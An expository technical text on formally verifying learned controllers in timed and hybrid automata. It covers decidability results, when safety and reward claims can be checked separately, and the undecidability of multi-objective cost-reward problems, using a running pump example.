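# Verifying safety and reward trade-offs of learned controllers in timed and hybrid systems

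## Timed systems, hybrid systems and learned controllers

Verifying a learned controller means trying to prove, from a mathematical model, how the controller behaves in every situation the model allows. A *learned controller* is a function from observed state to action, obtained by training and fixed before the proof begins. It may be a neural network, a decision tree or a table. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, name autonomous driving and energy systems among the intended uses, and point out that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures there. People who deploy such a controller usually want it to keep the system safe, or within a budget, while earning reward.

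The running example is a pump that must run for exactly 4 hours. In fast mode it uses 3 units of energy and yields 2 units of output an hour; in slow mode it uses 1 and yields 1. The pump starts in fast mode, and a learned controller chooses when to switch it permanently to slow mode. If it switches after t hours, the whole job uses 3t + (4 − t) = 4 + 2t units of energy and yields 2t + (4 − t) = 4 + t units of output. Energy therefore lies between 4 and 12, output lies between 4 and 8, and each extra unit of output requires two more units of energy. We can answer any question about this pump by hand, but that becomes difficult when the machine has dozens of modes and deadlines, or when a large neural network picks t.

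### Timed automata

The standard model for systems with deadlines is the timed automaton, which Alur and Dill (1994) developed in *A theory of timed automata* by adding clocks to finite automata. A timed automaton has finitely many *locations*, finitely many *clocks*, and edges between locations. The clocks hold real numbers, start at 0 and all advance at rate 1. Each edge has a *guard*, a condition such as x < 2 that compares clocks with constants and must hold when the automaton takes the edge, and a list of clocks that the edge *resets* to 0. In *Model Checking Real-Time Systems* (Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, 2018), a location can also have an *invariant*, a clock condition that must hold while the automaton stays there, which forces it to leave before the condition fails.

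A state consists of a location and a value for every clock. A *run* begins in the initial location with all clocks at 0 and alternates between waiting and taking edges. As an example, Bouyer and colleagues model a shared resource with one clock, x. The "acquire" edge resets x, and an invariant requires x ≤ 1 while the resource is in use. One run waits 5.4 time units, acquires the resource (x drops to 0), waits 0.8, releases it (x stays at 0.8), waits another 1.4 and acquires it again.

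The pump needs three locations, Fast, Slow and Done, and one clock x that no edge resets. Fast and Slow have the invariant x ≤ 4. The edge from Fast to Slow has no guard, because the pump may switch at any time, and the edge from Slow to Done has the guard x = 4. A pump that runs fast throughout switches at x = 4 and spends no time in Slow. Energy and output are *observers*, variables that accumulate along a run but cannot influence it. They are not clocks, because they grow at different rates in different locations. *Costs and Rewards in Priced Timed Automata* (Fränzle, Shirmohammadi and colleagues, 2018) computes each observer by multiplying the time spent in each location by that location's rate and adding the results. A switch at 1.5 hours gives 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 7 units of energy and 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 5.5 units of output.

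### Clock regions

The basic question about a timed automaton is *reachability*, or whether any run reaches one of a given set of locations. If those locations represent accidents, showing that no run reaches them proves safety. An algorithm cannot do this by listing every state, because there are uncountably many clock values.

Rounding time to a fine grid does not work in general. Alur and Dill give a small automaton in which an event b repeatedly follows an event a, each time after a strictly shorter delay. The automaton has infinite runs over real-valued time, but none if every event must fall on a multiple of a fixed step, however small.

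Their solution is to group clock values that the automaton cannot tell apart. Let M be the largest constant with which the automaton compares a clock (each clock has its own M). Two assignments of values to the clocks belong to the same *region* if they meet these conditions:

- each clock has the same integer part in both assignments, or exceeds its M in both;
- a clock that does not exceed its M has fractional part zero in both assignments or in neither;
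- any two clocks that do not exceed their M's have their fractional parts in the same order in both assignments.

The integer parts determine which guards hold now. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach its next integer first, and so which guards will become true next. For instance, y reaches 1 before x when x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, as it does whenever 0 < x < y < 1. Above M, a clock's exact value doesn't matter because no guard tests it.

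From any two states with the same location and region, the automaton can take the same edges into the same regions, though possibly after different delays. The automaton can therefore reach the target exactly when a finite graph, with one node for each pair of location and region, has a path to it. The pump's clock has ten regions: the five integers from 0 to 4, the four gaps between them, and everything above 4. Two clocks with largest constants 2 and 1 have 28 regions. For n clocks, the number of regions is at most n! · 2ⁿ times the product of (2M + 2) over all the clocks, where M is each clock's largest constant.

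That bound grows fast, reaching about 10²³ for ten clocks with largest constant 10. An algorithm can still search the graph without storing it, by guessing a path one node at a time and keeping only the current node, whose description is short. This puts reachability in the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Alur and Dill also showed that no problem in PSPACE is essentially harder than reachability. Their proof constructs a timed automaton that simulates a Turing machine confined to the tape cells of its input. The delay since the last marker event encodes the symbol in a cell, and two clocks per cell carry that symbol over to the next step. In practice, tools work with *zones*, which group many regions together.

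Regions preserve the order of events but not the exact delays. This doesn't affect reachability, but it matters a great deal for reward. For example, a pump that switches after 1.2 hours and one that switches after 1.8 hours follow the same path through the region graph, but the first uses 6.4 units of energy and the second uses 7.6.

### Hybrid automata

Unlike clocks, quantities such as temperature, speed and water level do not advance at rate 1. To model them, a *hybrid automaton* extends a finite automaton with continuous variables that follow differential equations, which depend on the current location, or *mode*. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* gives each mode an initial condition, an invariant and a *flow condition* (usually the differential equation), and each edge a *jump condition* that relates the variables' values just before the switch to those just after it.

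His first example is a thermostat. The temperature x obeys ẋ = −0.1x with the heater off and ẋ = 5 − 0.1x with it on. The heater may go on once x is below 19 and must be on by the time x falls to 18. It may go off once x is above 21 and must be off by the time x reaches 22. Starting at 20 degrees with the heater off, the temperature is 20e^(−0.1t), so the heater comes on between 0.51 and 1.05 time units later. The model doesn't fix the exact time, so a safety proof has to cover every possible time in that range.

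A timed automaton is the special case in which every variable has rate 1. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause, makes reachability undecidable. The pump's energy meter also changes its rate, from 3 to 1, but no guard can test it, and much of the theory of costs in timed automata depends on that restriction.

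### Learned controllers and the closed loop

The *plant* is the system under control, without its controller. The *closed loop* is the controller and the plant running together, each feeding the other. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write it as two equations. If N is the controller, P the plant and xₖ the state after k steps, then

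uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁) and xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ).

The controller reads the state and outputs an action u, the plant moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. This formulation records the state only when the controller makes a decision. If the plant entered a dangerous state and left it between two decisions, a safety check on the recorded states would miss it, so a faithful model of a physical system has to include how the state changes between decisions.

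A pump controller that reads only the elapsed time always switches at the same moment, and the closed loop has a single run. A controller that also reads, for example, the water level in a tank may switch earlier on some days than on others, so a proof about it has to cover every level the tank might have.

Checking a controller's individual decisions is a smaller task than checking the closed loop. Analysing the network alone can show whether it ever outputs "forward" when its sensors report an obstacle straight ahead. Whether the vehicle ever hits anything also depends on the plant and on many successive decisions. Marzari and colleagues warn that a controller can pass a robustness check at every step and still break a safety limit later, because small errors compound.

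Many learned controllers are trained by trial and reward, which is called *reinforcement learning*. The usual model for this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has finite sets of states and actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. It often has a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. In this literature, a controller is called a *policy*. Once the policy is fixed, the system's behaviour depends only on chance, so we can ask for the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state or for the expected total reward. For example, if each hour in fast mode broke the pump with probability 1 in 100, the probability of a breakdown within two hours in that mode would be 1 − 0.99², just under 2 per cent.

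### What an algorithm can decide

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input. It is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer, and *undecidable* otherwise. It is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm halts on every input whose answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. A semi-decidable problem can therefore be undecidable. The input must be a finite text, and not every set of real numbers can be written as one, so *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) requires hybrid automata to be written with polynomials and rational coefficients.

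The same chapter contains an example of semi-decidability. The algorithm starts from the initial states, adds every state that the system can reach by waiting or by one jump, checks whether any of them is unsafe, and repeats. If the system is unsafe, some finite run leads to an unsafe state, and the search will find it, provided that the computer can work out each round exactly. If the system is safe, the set of states may keep growing forever, so the algorithm may never confirm that the system is safe.

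For decidable problems the next concern is cost, and three classes come up repeatedly:

- NP: every yes-answer has a proof that a computer can check in time polynomial in the length of the input.
- PSPACE: a computer can find the answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: every yes-answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

NP lies inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently. Reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete. Schilling and Zimmermann note that it is NP-complete to decide whether, in a single pass, a neural network of the common ReLU type maps some input within given linear limits to an output within given linear limits.

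### Two-counter machines and reductions

Most undecidability proofs in this field start from a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer that runs a numbered list of instructions on two counters, each holding a whole number from 0 upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (leaving 0 at 0), or jump to a given line if a counter is 0. The last line is STOP. The machine begins at line 0 with both counters at 0. Its *halting problem* is to decide whether it ever reaches STOP, which is undecidable.

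In one three-line program, line 0 adds 1 to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is 0, and line 2 is STOP. The second counter stays at 0, so the program loops forever while the first counter grows. If line 1 tests the first counter instead, that counter is already 1, so the program moves on to line 2 and stops.

A *reduction* carries this undecidability over to another problem. For any two-counter machine, Schilling and Zimmermann build a neural network with three inputs and three outputs. Given the current line number and the two counters, the network outputs their values one step later. The plant only feeds the network's output back as the next input, so the closed loop simulates the machine step by step from (0, 0, 0) and reaches a state with the line number of STOP exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability in closed loops with neural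 networks could therefore solve the halting problem by running on the network built for each machine. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, no such reachability algorithm exists.

The closed loop in this proof has one initial state, no randomness and an idle plant. The algorithm fails because both the number of steps and the size of the counters are unbounded. For a horizon of a thousand steps, one could find the answer by running the loop for a thousand steps.

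### One system and a class of systems

An undecidability theorem for a class of models means that any automatic verifier that never gives a wrong answer must run forever or give up on some models in the class. A particular model in the class may still be verifiable. The looping program above belongs to an undecidable class, but we can prove that it never stops because the second counter is 0 at the start and no instruction changes it. Engineers can sometimes verify a real controller in the same way, by finding a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

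The pump by itself is a timed automaton, and reachability for timed automata is decidable. When a neural network controls the switch, its decisions can depend on real-valued readings in ways that no guard can express. The closed loop may then no longer be a timed automaton, so the decidability result does not automatically carry over.

### Verifying a controller and finding one

Verification checks whether a given controller makes the closed loop meet a claim on every run. *Synthesis* is the search for a controller that does so. Suppose the pump may use at most 8 units of energy and must deliver at least 5.5 units of output. Verifying the controller that switches at 1.5 hours means computing its energy use (7) and output (5.5) and comparing them with those limits. Synthesis means solving for the switching time, which can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2 hours. When the environment can also make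 choices, synthesis becomes a game. Bouyer and colleagues model it as a *timed game*, in which the controller must succeed against the worst behaviour of everything outside its control.

If the plant allows every choice that a controller could make, its runs include those of every possible closed loop, so a limit that holds on all runs of the plant alone holds under any controller, trained or not. A particular controller can also satisfy a limit that the plant alone can break. Without a controller, the pump can use 12 units of energy, which exceeds the limit of 8, but the controller that switches at 1.5 hours never uses more than 7.

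## Which safety and reward claims can be checked one at a time

A claim about both safety and reward may amount to two separate claims, one about each. An engineer can then verify them one at a time, perhaps with different tools. Other claims depend on how safety and reward occur together, so separate checks cannot settle them.

To see the difference, suppose the pump's controller aims to switch to slow mode after 1 hour but may switch up to 0.2 hours early or late. The switching time t then ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 hours, and the closed loop has one run for each value of t. A run uses 4 + 2t units of energy and yields 4 + t units of output, so energy ranges from 5.6 to 6.4 units and output from 4.8 to 5.2.

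Given an upper limit on energy and a lower limit on output, a joint claim can take five forms:

- (a) every run meets both limits;
- (b) some run meets both limits;
- (c) no run breaks both limits;
- (d) no other controller does better on both energy and output;
- (e) a probabilistic version of one of these, such as "a run meets both limits with probability at least 0.95".

Claim (a) is a *conjunctive claim*. Claims (b), (c) and (d) are *trade-off claims* because they relate the objectives within a single run or controller. Probabilistic claims can be either type. Which claims can be checked separately follows from elementary logic, and the pump calculations are also deductions.

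### Limits on every run

Claim (a) always splits. If every run meets both limits, then every run meets each of them. Conversely, if some run broke either limit, the separate check on that limit would fail. In symbols, with E(r) for the energy and Y(r) for the output of a run r, "for all" distributes over "and":

∀r (E(r) ≤ e and Y(r) ≥ y) ⟺ (∀r E(r) ≤ e) and (∀r Y(r) ≥ y).

Every run of the imprecise pump therefore uses at most 6.4 units of energy and yields at least 4.8 units of output. The latest switch causes the highest energy use and the earliest switch causes the lowest output. These are different runs, but the claim still holds because it doesn't require both extremes to occur together.

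Checking safety and reward separately is useful because most verification tools for learned controllers deal only with safety. The survey by Marzari and colleagues gives six formal definitions of verification problems, and none includes a reward limit. An engineer can still prove that a controller is safe and also meets a reward limit by using a safety tool for the first part and a separate method for the second. Each proof can use its own simplified model, provided that the model includes every run of the real system.

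Checking each claim separately doesn't work if the controller hasn't been found yet. With exact switching, one controller can keep the pump's energy down to 5 units by switching within half an hour, and another can deliver 7 units of output by waiting at least 3 hours to switch. No controller can do both, so finding a controller that meets each limit doesn't show that one controller meets both.

### Trade-offs within a run

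Claim (b) has the same difficulty, but with runs instead of controllers. With limits of 5.8 on energy and 5.1 on output, the imprecise pump has a run that meets the energy limit (t = 0.8) and another that meets the output limit (t = 1.2). No run meets both, because the energy limit requires t ≤ 0.9 and the output limit requires t ≥ 1.1. Separate checks can refute claim (b) by showing that no run meets one of the limits, but they cannot prove it. Fränzle and colleagues study this question for timed automata as the *Pareto Domination Problem*, which is undecidable for a large enough mixture of costs and rewards.

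If the limits are 6 units of energy and 5 units of output, claim (c) is true even though both separate checks fail. The pump uses more than 6 units of energy only if it switches after 1 hour, and yields less than 5 units of output only if it switches before 1 hour, so no run does both. But a switch at 1.2 hours uses 6.4 units of energy, and a switch at 0.8 hours yields only 4.8 units of output, so neither limit holds on every run.

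Even the exact range of each quantity is not enough to decide claim (c). A different pump might have only two runs, one using 5.6 units of energy to yield 5.2 of output and the other using 6.4 to yield 4.8. Its highest and lowest values are the same as the imprecise pump's, but its second run breaks both limits. A method that computes only these extremes gets identical results for the two pumps, so it cannot distinguish them.

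Claim (c) fails exactly when some run uses too much energy and yields too little output. Apart from the strict inequalities, deciding whether such a run exists is the Pareto Domination Problem with cost and reward swapped.

Sometimes a single check on a combined quantity proves claim (c). Fränzle and colleagues point out that an extra observer can track a weighted sum of existing ones. For the pump, twice the output minus the energy grows at rate 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 in fast mode and 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 in slow mode, so it equals 4 at the end of every 4-hour run. The energy used is therefore twice the output minus 4, and a run that yields less than 5 uses less than 6.

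This method needs a positive weight w such that energy − 6 ≤ w × (output − 5) on every run, and such a weight may not exist even when the claim is true. Suppose a system has one run with energy 6.5 and output 5.1, and another with energy 5.9 and output 4. Neither run breaks both limits, but the first requires w to be at least 5 and the second requires it to be at most 0.1.

### Comparing controllers

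Claim (d) compares a controller with its alternatives. One way to score a controller is by its worst cases, which are the highest energy and the lowest output over all its runs. An alternative beats it if it is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on one.

A pump controller that aims to switch after s hours, with an error of up to 0.2 hours, has a worst-case energy use of 4.4 + 2s and a worst-case output of 3.8 + s. Aiming later raises both, so no controller with this error can do better than the one that aims at 1 hour on one objective without doing worse on the other. Claim (d) therefore holds for that controller, even though it is best at neither objective.

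A more precise controller that also aims at 1 hour but has an error of only 0.1 scores 6.2 and 4.9, both better. The answer therefore depends on which controllers count as alternatives. The closed loop of the given controller does not determine those alternatives or their scores, so verifying claim (d) requires working out from the plant what other controllers could achieve.

### Claims about probabilities

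Suppose every switching time from 0.8 to 1.2 hours is equally likely. The pump then meets the energy limit of 6 and the output limit of 5 with probability 1/2 each. A claim that each probability is at least 1/2 can be checked one limit at a time, but a claim about the probability of meeting both limits in the same run cannot, because the two separate probabilities don't determine it. This pump meets both with probability 0, since only a switch at exactly 1 hour does so. If the two runs of the other pump are equally likely, it also meets each limit with probability 1/2, but it meets both with probability 1/2.

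Separate checks do give a lower bound on the probability that a controller meets all its limits. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If a controller meets each of two limits with probability 0.99, it meets both with probability at least 0.98. If it meets each with probability 1, it meets both with probability 1, so the probability-one version of claim (a) can be split into separate checks, just as claim (a) can.

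A fixed policy in a fully probabilistic model gives a single point, with one number for each objective. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the starting state and the policy (which they call a "strategy", and which may use memory and choose actions at random) together determine a probability distribution over runs. Each property then has exactly one probability.

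In their small example, a controller chooses among three actions and has two targets. The first action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. The second action reaches only the second target, with probability 0.8. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5, so a trained policy that always takes it has the point (0.5, 0.5). A *Pareto curve* requires comparing strategies. It consists of the achievable points that no other achievable point dominates, including points achieved by choosing between actions at random. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, compute successive approximations of such curves.

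The example also shows why a claim that some strategy meets several requirements can't be checked one requirement at a time. One strategy reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and another reaches the second with probability 0.8, but no single strategy does both. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) extends earlier work on a single probability limit to several limits at once, possibly on different quantities.

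A fixed policy can have many points if the model is not fully specified. For example, the designer may know only that the pump's breakdown probability is between 1 and 2 per cent an hour.

### Weighted sums, constraints and safety-first ordering

To train a controller, designers usually combine safety and reward into a single optimisation problem. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares three ways to do this. Let R(x) be the risk of a policy x, its probability of an unsafe outcome, and C(x) its cost, the negative of its expected reward.

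- A *weighted sum* minimises C(x) + λR(x), where λ is the price of risk.
- A *constraint* minimises C(x) among the policies with R(x) ≤ δ, where δ is the permitted risk.
- A *safety-first* or *lexicographic* ordering minimises R(x), and uses C(x) only to choose between policies with equal risk.

In one example of the difference, an agent must reach a target near an unsafe region. The weighted sum leads to a short path through the region, while safety-first ordering leads to a longer path around it. The constraint can lead to either, depending on δ.

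A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between two objectives but can't impose a limit on either. Suppose a designer chooses the pump's exact switching time t to maximise output minus λ times energy, which equals 4 − 4λ + (1 − 2λ)t. The best choice is to run fast for all 4 hours if λ is below 1/2, and to switch immediately if λ is above 1/2. If λ is exactly 1/2, every switching time scores the same, so no weight makes 1.5 hours the single best time to switch.

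A constraint does express a limit. If energy can be at most 8, the highest output is 6, achieved by switching at 2 hours. But staying well below the limit counts no more than just meeting it, and the constraint's meaning depends on whether it applies to the average run or to every run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common versions and note that policies that satisfy a limit with probability 1 are usually safer than policies that satisfy it on average, but also earn less reward.

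*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left earns reward but causes one unit of damage, and right ends the episode. If the agent chooses at random with equal probability, its expected damage is 1, so it meets a limit of 1 on average damage. But in a quarter of episodes it goes left at least twice and exceeds 1 unit of damage.

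To meet that limit in every episode and still earn as much as possible, the agent should go left once and then right. It has to remember how much damage it has already done, so Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget to the state. A budget that the controller reads can influence the run and is no longer an observer, so verification results about timed automata with observers may not apply.

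A limit on an average can still imply a limit on probability. Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality to show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent there. A limit on this probability does not imply the same limit on the expected number of steps, because a system that enters an unsafe state with probability 0.01 and then stays for 50 steps spends 0.5 steps there on average. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a suitable limit on expected cost implies a probabilistic safety limit, but that the two are not equivalent.

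A safety-first ordering ranks any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, below any safe alternative. Shakerinava and colleagues formalise this as an axiom and prove that no single numerical reward can represent such preferences. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) develop learning algorithms for these orderings and prove that the algorithms converge to optimal policies.

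Safety-first ordering allows no trade-offs between objectives. If saving energy comes first, the pump must switch immediately and yield only 4 units of output, however valuable further output might be. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore recommend the ordering only for objectives that cannot be traded off. If the unsafe outcome is instead "using more than 8 units", the pump switches at 2 hours under safety-first ordering, as it does under the constraint. When no policy can meet a constraint, the constrained problem has no solution, but safety-first ordering still ranks the policy with the lowest risk highest.

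### Why a high weighted reward does not establish safety

With a weighted reward, good enough performance on one objective can offset a failure on the other. Suppose the pump's score is its output minus 0.4 times its energy. Running fast for 4 hours scores 8 − 4.8 = 3.2, while switching at 1.5 hours scores 5.5 − 2.8 = 2.7. Running fast for 4 hours scores higher even though it uses 12 units of energy, which exceeds the limit of 8.

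Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found the same problem in published reward functions for self-driving cars. Nine of the functions could be used to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher score.

They also calculated how much risk each reward function tolerates. Let p be the proportion of successful trips at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

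G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward. If a success scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90, then p = 0.9, and a car that crashes on one trip in twenty scores better than a parked one. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. Even the strictest tolerated about 2,000 times as many crashes, though one of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

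If the crash penalty is much larger, a controller that still drives badly may learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raising the penalty to its full value during training.

A proven average score can still put an upper bound on the risk of a crash if we know the highest possible scores for safe trips and for crashes. Suppose that safe trips score at most 10 and crashes at most −90. If a fraction q of trips end in a crash, the average is at most 10 − 100q, so an average of 9 means at most one trip in a hundred ends in a crash.

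## Cost and reward limits on one run of a timed automaton

The Pareto Domination Problem, which asks whether some run of a timed automaton meets all the given cost and reward limits, is undecidable in general. Algorithms exist for models with at most three observers (variables that track a cost or reward), for models with only costs or only rewards, and for any number of observers if the user accepts a small tolerance.

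### The exact problem and the gap problem

A *multi-priced timed automaton* is a timed automaton with several observers, each of which grows at a fixed rate in each location. Fränzle and colleagues require the rates to be non-negative integers and the guards to compare clocks with integers using ≤ or ≥. Edges cannot test or reset observers. Some locations are *accepting*, and a run is accepting if it ends in one of them.

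This definition has no invariants, so the pump's edge from Fast to Slow gets the guard x ≤ 4 instead. Done is the accepting location.

The user labels each observer as a cost or a reward and sets a target for it. The Pareto Domination Problem is to decide whether some accepting run dominates the targets, meaning that every cost is at most its target and every reward is at least its target.

The *Gap Domination Problem* adds a tolerance ε > 0. A correct algorithm must answer:

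- "dominated" if some accepting run beats every target by at least ε;
- "not dominated" if no accepting run meets all the targets.

If some run meets the targets but none beats them all by ε, either answer counts as correct.

With a tolerance of 0.5, three targets give three different outcomes for the pump, whose energy use and output are 4 + 2t and 4 + t if it switches after t hours:

| Target (energy, output) | Switching times that meet it | Switching times that beat it by 0.5 | Gap answer |
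|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | t = 1 only | none | either |
| (8, 5) | 1 ≤ t ≤ 2 | 1.5 ≤ t ≤ 1.75 | "dominated" |
| (6, 6) | none | none | "not dominated" |

For (8, 5), the algorithm must return "dominated" at any tolerance up to 2/3. For (6, 5), no positive tolerance forces an answer, because the only run that meets the target meets both limits exactly. That target lies on the pump's Pareto curve, the line segment from (4, 4) to (12, 8).

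If an algorithm for the gap problem answers "dominated", then some run meets every target, because the algorithm must answer "not dominated" when no run does. If it answers "not dominated", then no run beats every target by ε.

### Why the exact problem is undecidable

The proof starts from *Hilbert's tenth problem*, which is to decide whether a polynomial with whole-number coefficients equals zero for some choice of positive whole numbers. No algorithm can do this for every polynomial. Fränzle and colleagues first break the polynomial equation into small equations of the forms X = Y + Z and X = YZ. For example, a² = 2b² + 1 becomes A = a·a, B = b·b, C = B + B, U = U·U and A = C + U. Since U is positive, U = U·U means that U is 1. One solution is a = 3 and b = 2.

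They then build an automaton that has a run with the right totals exactly when these equations have a solution. Each unknown needs a clock to store it. The unknowns can be arbitrarily large, but guards cannot distinguish clock values above a fixed constant, so the automaton stores the number n as the clock value 1/n.

Every clock, including a reference clock r, runs from 0 to 1, and then the automaton resets it to 0. Since all the clocks repeat with period 1, a clock x has the same value, x*, each time r reaches 1. The automaton sets these values at the start by resetting the clocks at arbitrary moments.

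An observer and a loop can check whether x* has the form 1/n, which guards cannot do because they compare clocks only with whole numbers. In each cycle, r reaches 1 exactly x* time units after x returns to 0. An observer with rate 1 between those two moments and rate 0 otherwise gains x* per cycle, or n·x* after n cycles. The automaton may leave the loop after any number of cycles, so if the observer has to finish at exactly 1, x* must be 1/n for some n. A clock value of 0.25 passes after four cycles, but 0.3 never passes because the observer reaches 0.9 after three cycles and 1.2 after four.

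To force an observer to finish at exactly 1, the automaton keeps two copies of it, one as a cost and one as a reward. Both have a target of 1, which is an upper limit for the cost and a lower limit for the reward. Since both copies finish with the same total, that total must be 1. The proof needs both costs and rewards because it relies on this trick.

A similar loop measures quotients. Suppose clocks x and y store the numbers X and Y, so that x* = 1/X and y* = 1/Y. In each cycle, one observer gains y* and another gains x*. If the observer that gains y* must finish at 1, the loop runs exactly Y times, and the other observer gains Y·x* = Y/X in total.

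- To check X = Y + Z, the automaton adds Y/X and then Z/X to the same observer, which must finish at 1. For 5 = 2 + 3, the total is 2/5 + 3/5 = 1.
- To check X = YZ, an observer can add Y/X and then 1 − z*, which is the time from the start of a cycle until z reaches 1. The total is 1 exactly when Y/X = 1/Z. For 6 = 2 × 3, it is 2/6 + 1 − 1/3 = 1.

With one such gadget for each small equation, the automaton has a run that meets every target if and only if the original polynomial has a zero. An algorithm for the Pareto Domination Problem would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists. This also means that no algorithm can compute the exact Pareto curve of every multi-priced timed automaton.

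This result holds even for observers that use only the rates 0 and 1. It also holds for a fixed, though large, number of observers, because there are *universal* polynomial equations, with 58 unknowns and degree 4, that can represent all the others.

The problem remains undecidable even if only one observer is a reward and the rest are costs, provided larger rates are allowed. The reward equals the sum of all the costs, and its target is the sum of their targets. If every cost is at most its target and the sum of the costs is at least the sum of the targets, every cost must equal its target. The same argument works with one cost and many rewards.

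### Runs as averages of whole-number runs

The positive results all depend on one fact: every run is a weighted average of runs that take edges only at whole-number times.

To see why, fix the sequence of edges and let tᵢ be the time the run takes edge i. At that moment a clock has the value tᵢ − tⱼ, where j is the last edge that reset it, or tᵢ if no edge has. Each guard therefore limits the difference between two of these times, as in t₃ − t₁ ≤ 2. Together the guards define a polyhedron of possible timings. Because the guards limit differences and use whole-number constants, the polyhedron's corners have whole-number coordinates, and every possible timing is a weighted average of whole-number timings.

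The observers' totals are a linear function of the times, so the same weights also average the totals. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. So for an automaton with d observers, the totals of any run are a weighted average of the totals of at most d + 1 whole-number runs. Conversely, any weighted average of runs along the same edges is also a run, because the polyhedron is convex.

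For the pump, two whole-number runs are enough. Switching at 1.5 hours is 5/8 of the way towards switching at once and 3/8 of the way towards switching at 4 hours, and its totals are

5/8 × (4, 4) + 3/8 × (12, 8) = (7, 5.5).

The weights describe a single run, not a random choice between two schedules, and that run switches at the weighted average of 0 and 4.

Fränzle and colleagues find suitable groups of whole-number runs by constructing a *simplex automaton*, which runs d + 1 copies of the original automaton side by side. The copies take the same edges but can wait for different whole numbers of time units. Clock values above the largest constant all count as one value, so each copy has finitely many combinations of location and clock values. Each copy also has one counter per observer, which never decreases and is not tested by any edge. The pump's simplex automaton has three copies and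 six counters.

The counter values that the simplex automaton can reach form a finite number of families. Each family has the form

v + n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₖuₖ,

where v and the u's are fixed vectors of whole numbers and each n can be any whole number from 0 upwards. Roughly, v comes from a path through the automaton, each u comes from a loop that the path can include, and each n counts how often the run repeats that loop.

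The Pareto Domination Problem then becomes a system of inequalities. Let γ₁, …, γ_(d+1) be the totals of the whole-number runs and λ₁, …, λ_(d+1) their weights. The weights are real numbers, at least 0, that add up to 1. The question is whether some reachable totals and some weights make

λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂ + … + λ_(d+1)γ_(d+1)

meet the target. Since each γ depends on loop counts, the system contains products of a loop count and a weight, such as n₁λ₂, and is therefore called *bilinear*. These products make the system difficult. If we knew the loop counts, only linear inequalities in the weights would remain.

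The pump has no loops, so its system is linear. If λ is the weight on switching at 4 hours, the target (6, 5) requires 4 + 8λ ≤ 6 and 4 + 4λ ≥ 5. The only solution is λ = 1/4, which means switching after 1 hour.

The exact problem is also semi-decidable, because an algorithm can try every combination of loop counts in turn and solve the linear inequalities for each. The search will eventually find a run that meets the target if one exists, but otherwise it may continue forever.

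### Only costs or only rewards

Larsen and Rasmussen had earlier proved, in *Optimal Conditional Reachability for Multi-priced Timed Automata* (2005), that when every observer in the model is a cost, an algorithm can minimise one cost while keeping the others below given limits.

In one example, cost A grows at rate 1 and cost B at rate 4 in the first location. In the second location, A grows at rate 2 and B at rate 1. Moving from the first location to the second adds 1 to B. The run must last at least 2 time units, with at least 1 of them in the second location. If B has no limit, the lowest possible value of A is 3, reached by spending 1 time unit in each location, which makes B equal to 6.

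If B can be at most 4, the best run spends 1/3 of a time unit in the first location and 5/3 in the second. This gives A = 1/3 + 10/3 = 11/3 and B = 4/3 + 1 + 5/3 = 4. The best run with whole-number times spends no time in the first location and 2 time units in the second, which gives A = 4. With a single cost and no other limits, whole-number times would be enough, because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner of the polyhedron.

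Larsen and Rasmussen's algorithm searches through zones, the groups of clock values that practical tools use. It attaches linear functions to each zone that give the possible costs at every clock value in it. It also includes weighted averages of those costs, for the reason shown in the example. It discards a new zone if it has already explored a zone in the same location that contains the new one and has costs at least as low.

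The search always ends because this comparison is a *well-quasi-order*, meaning that in every infinite sequence of zones, some zone makes a later one redundant. This argument does not bound how long the search takes. Lower limits, such as a minimum reward, were left to future work.

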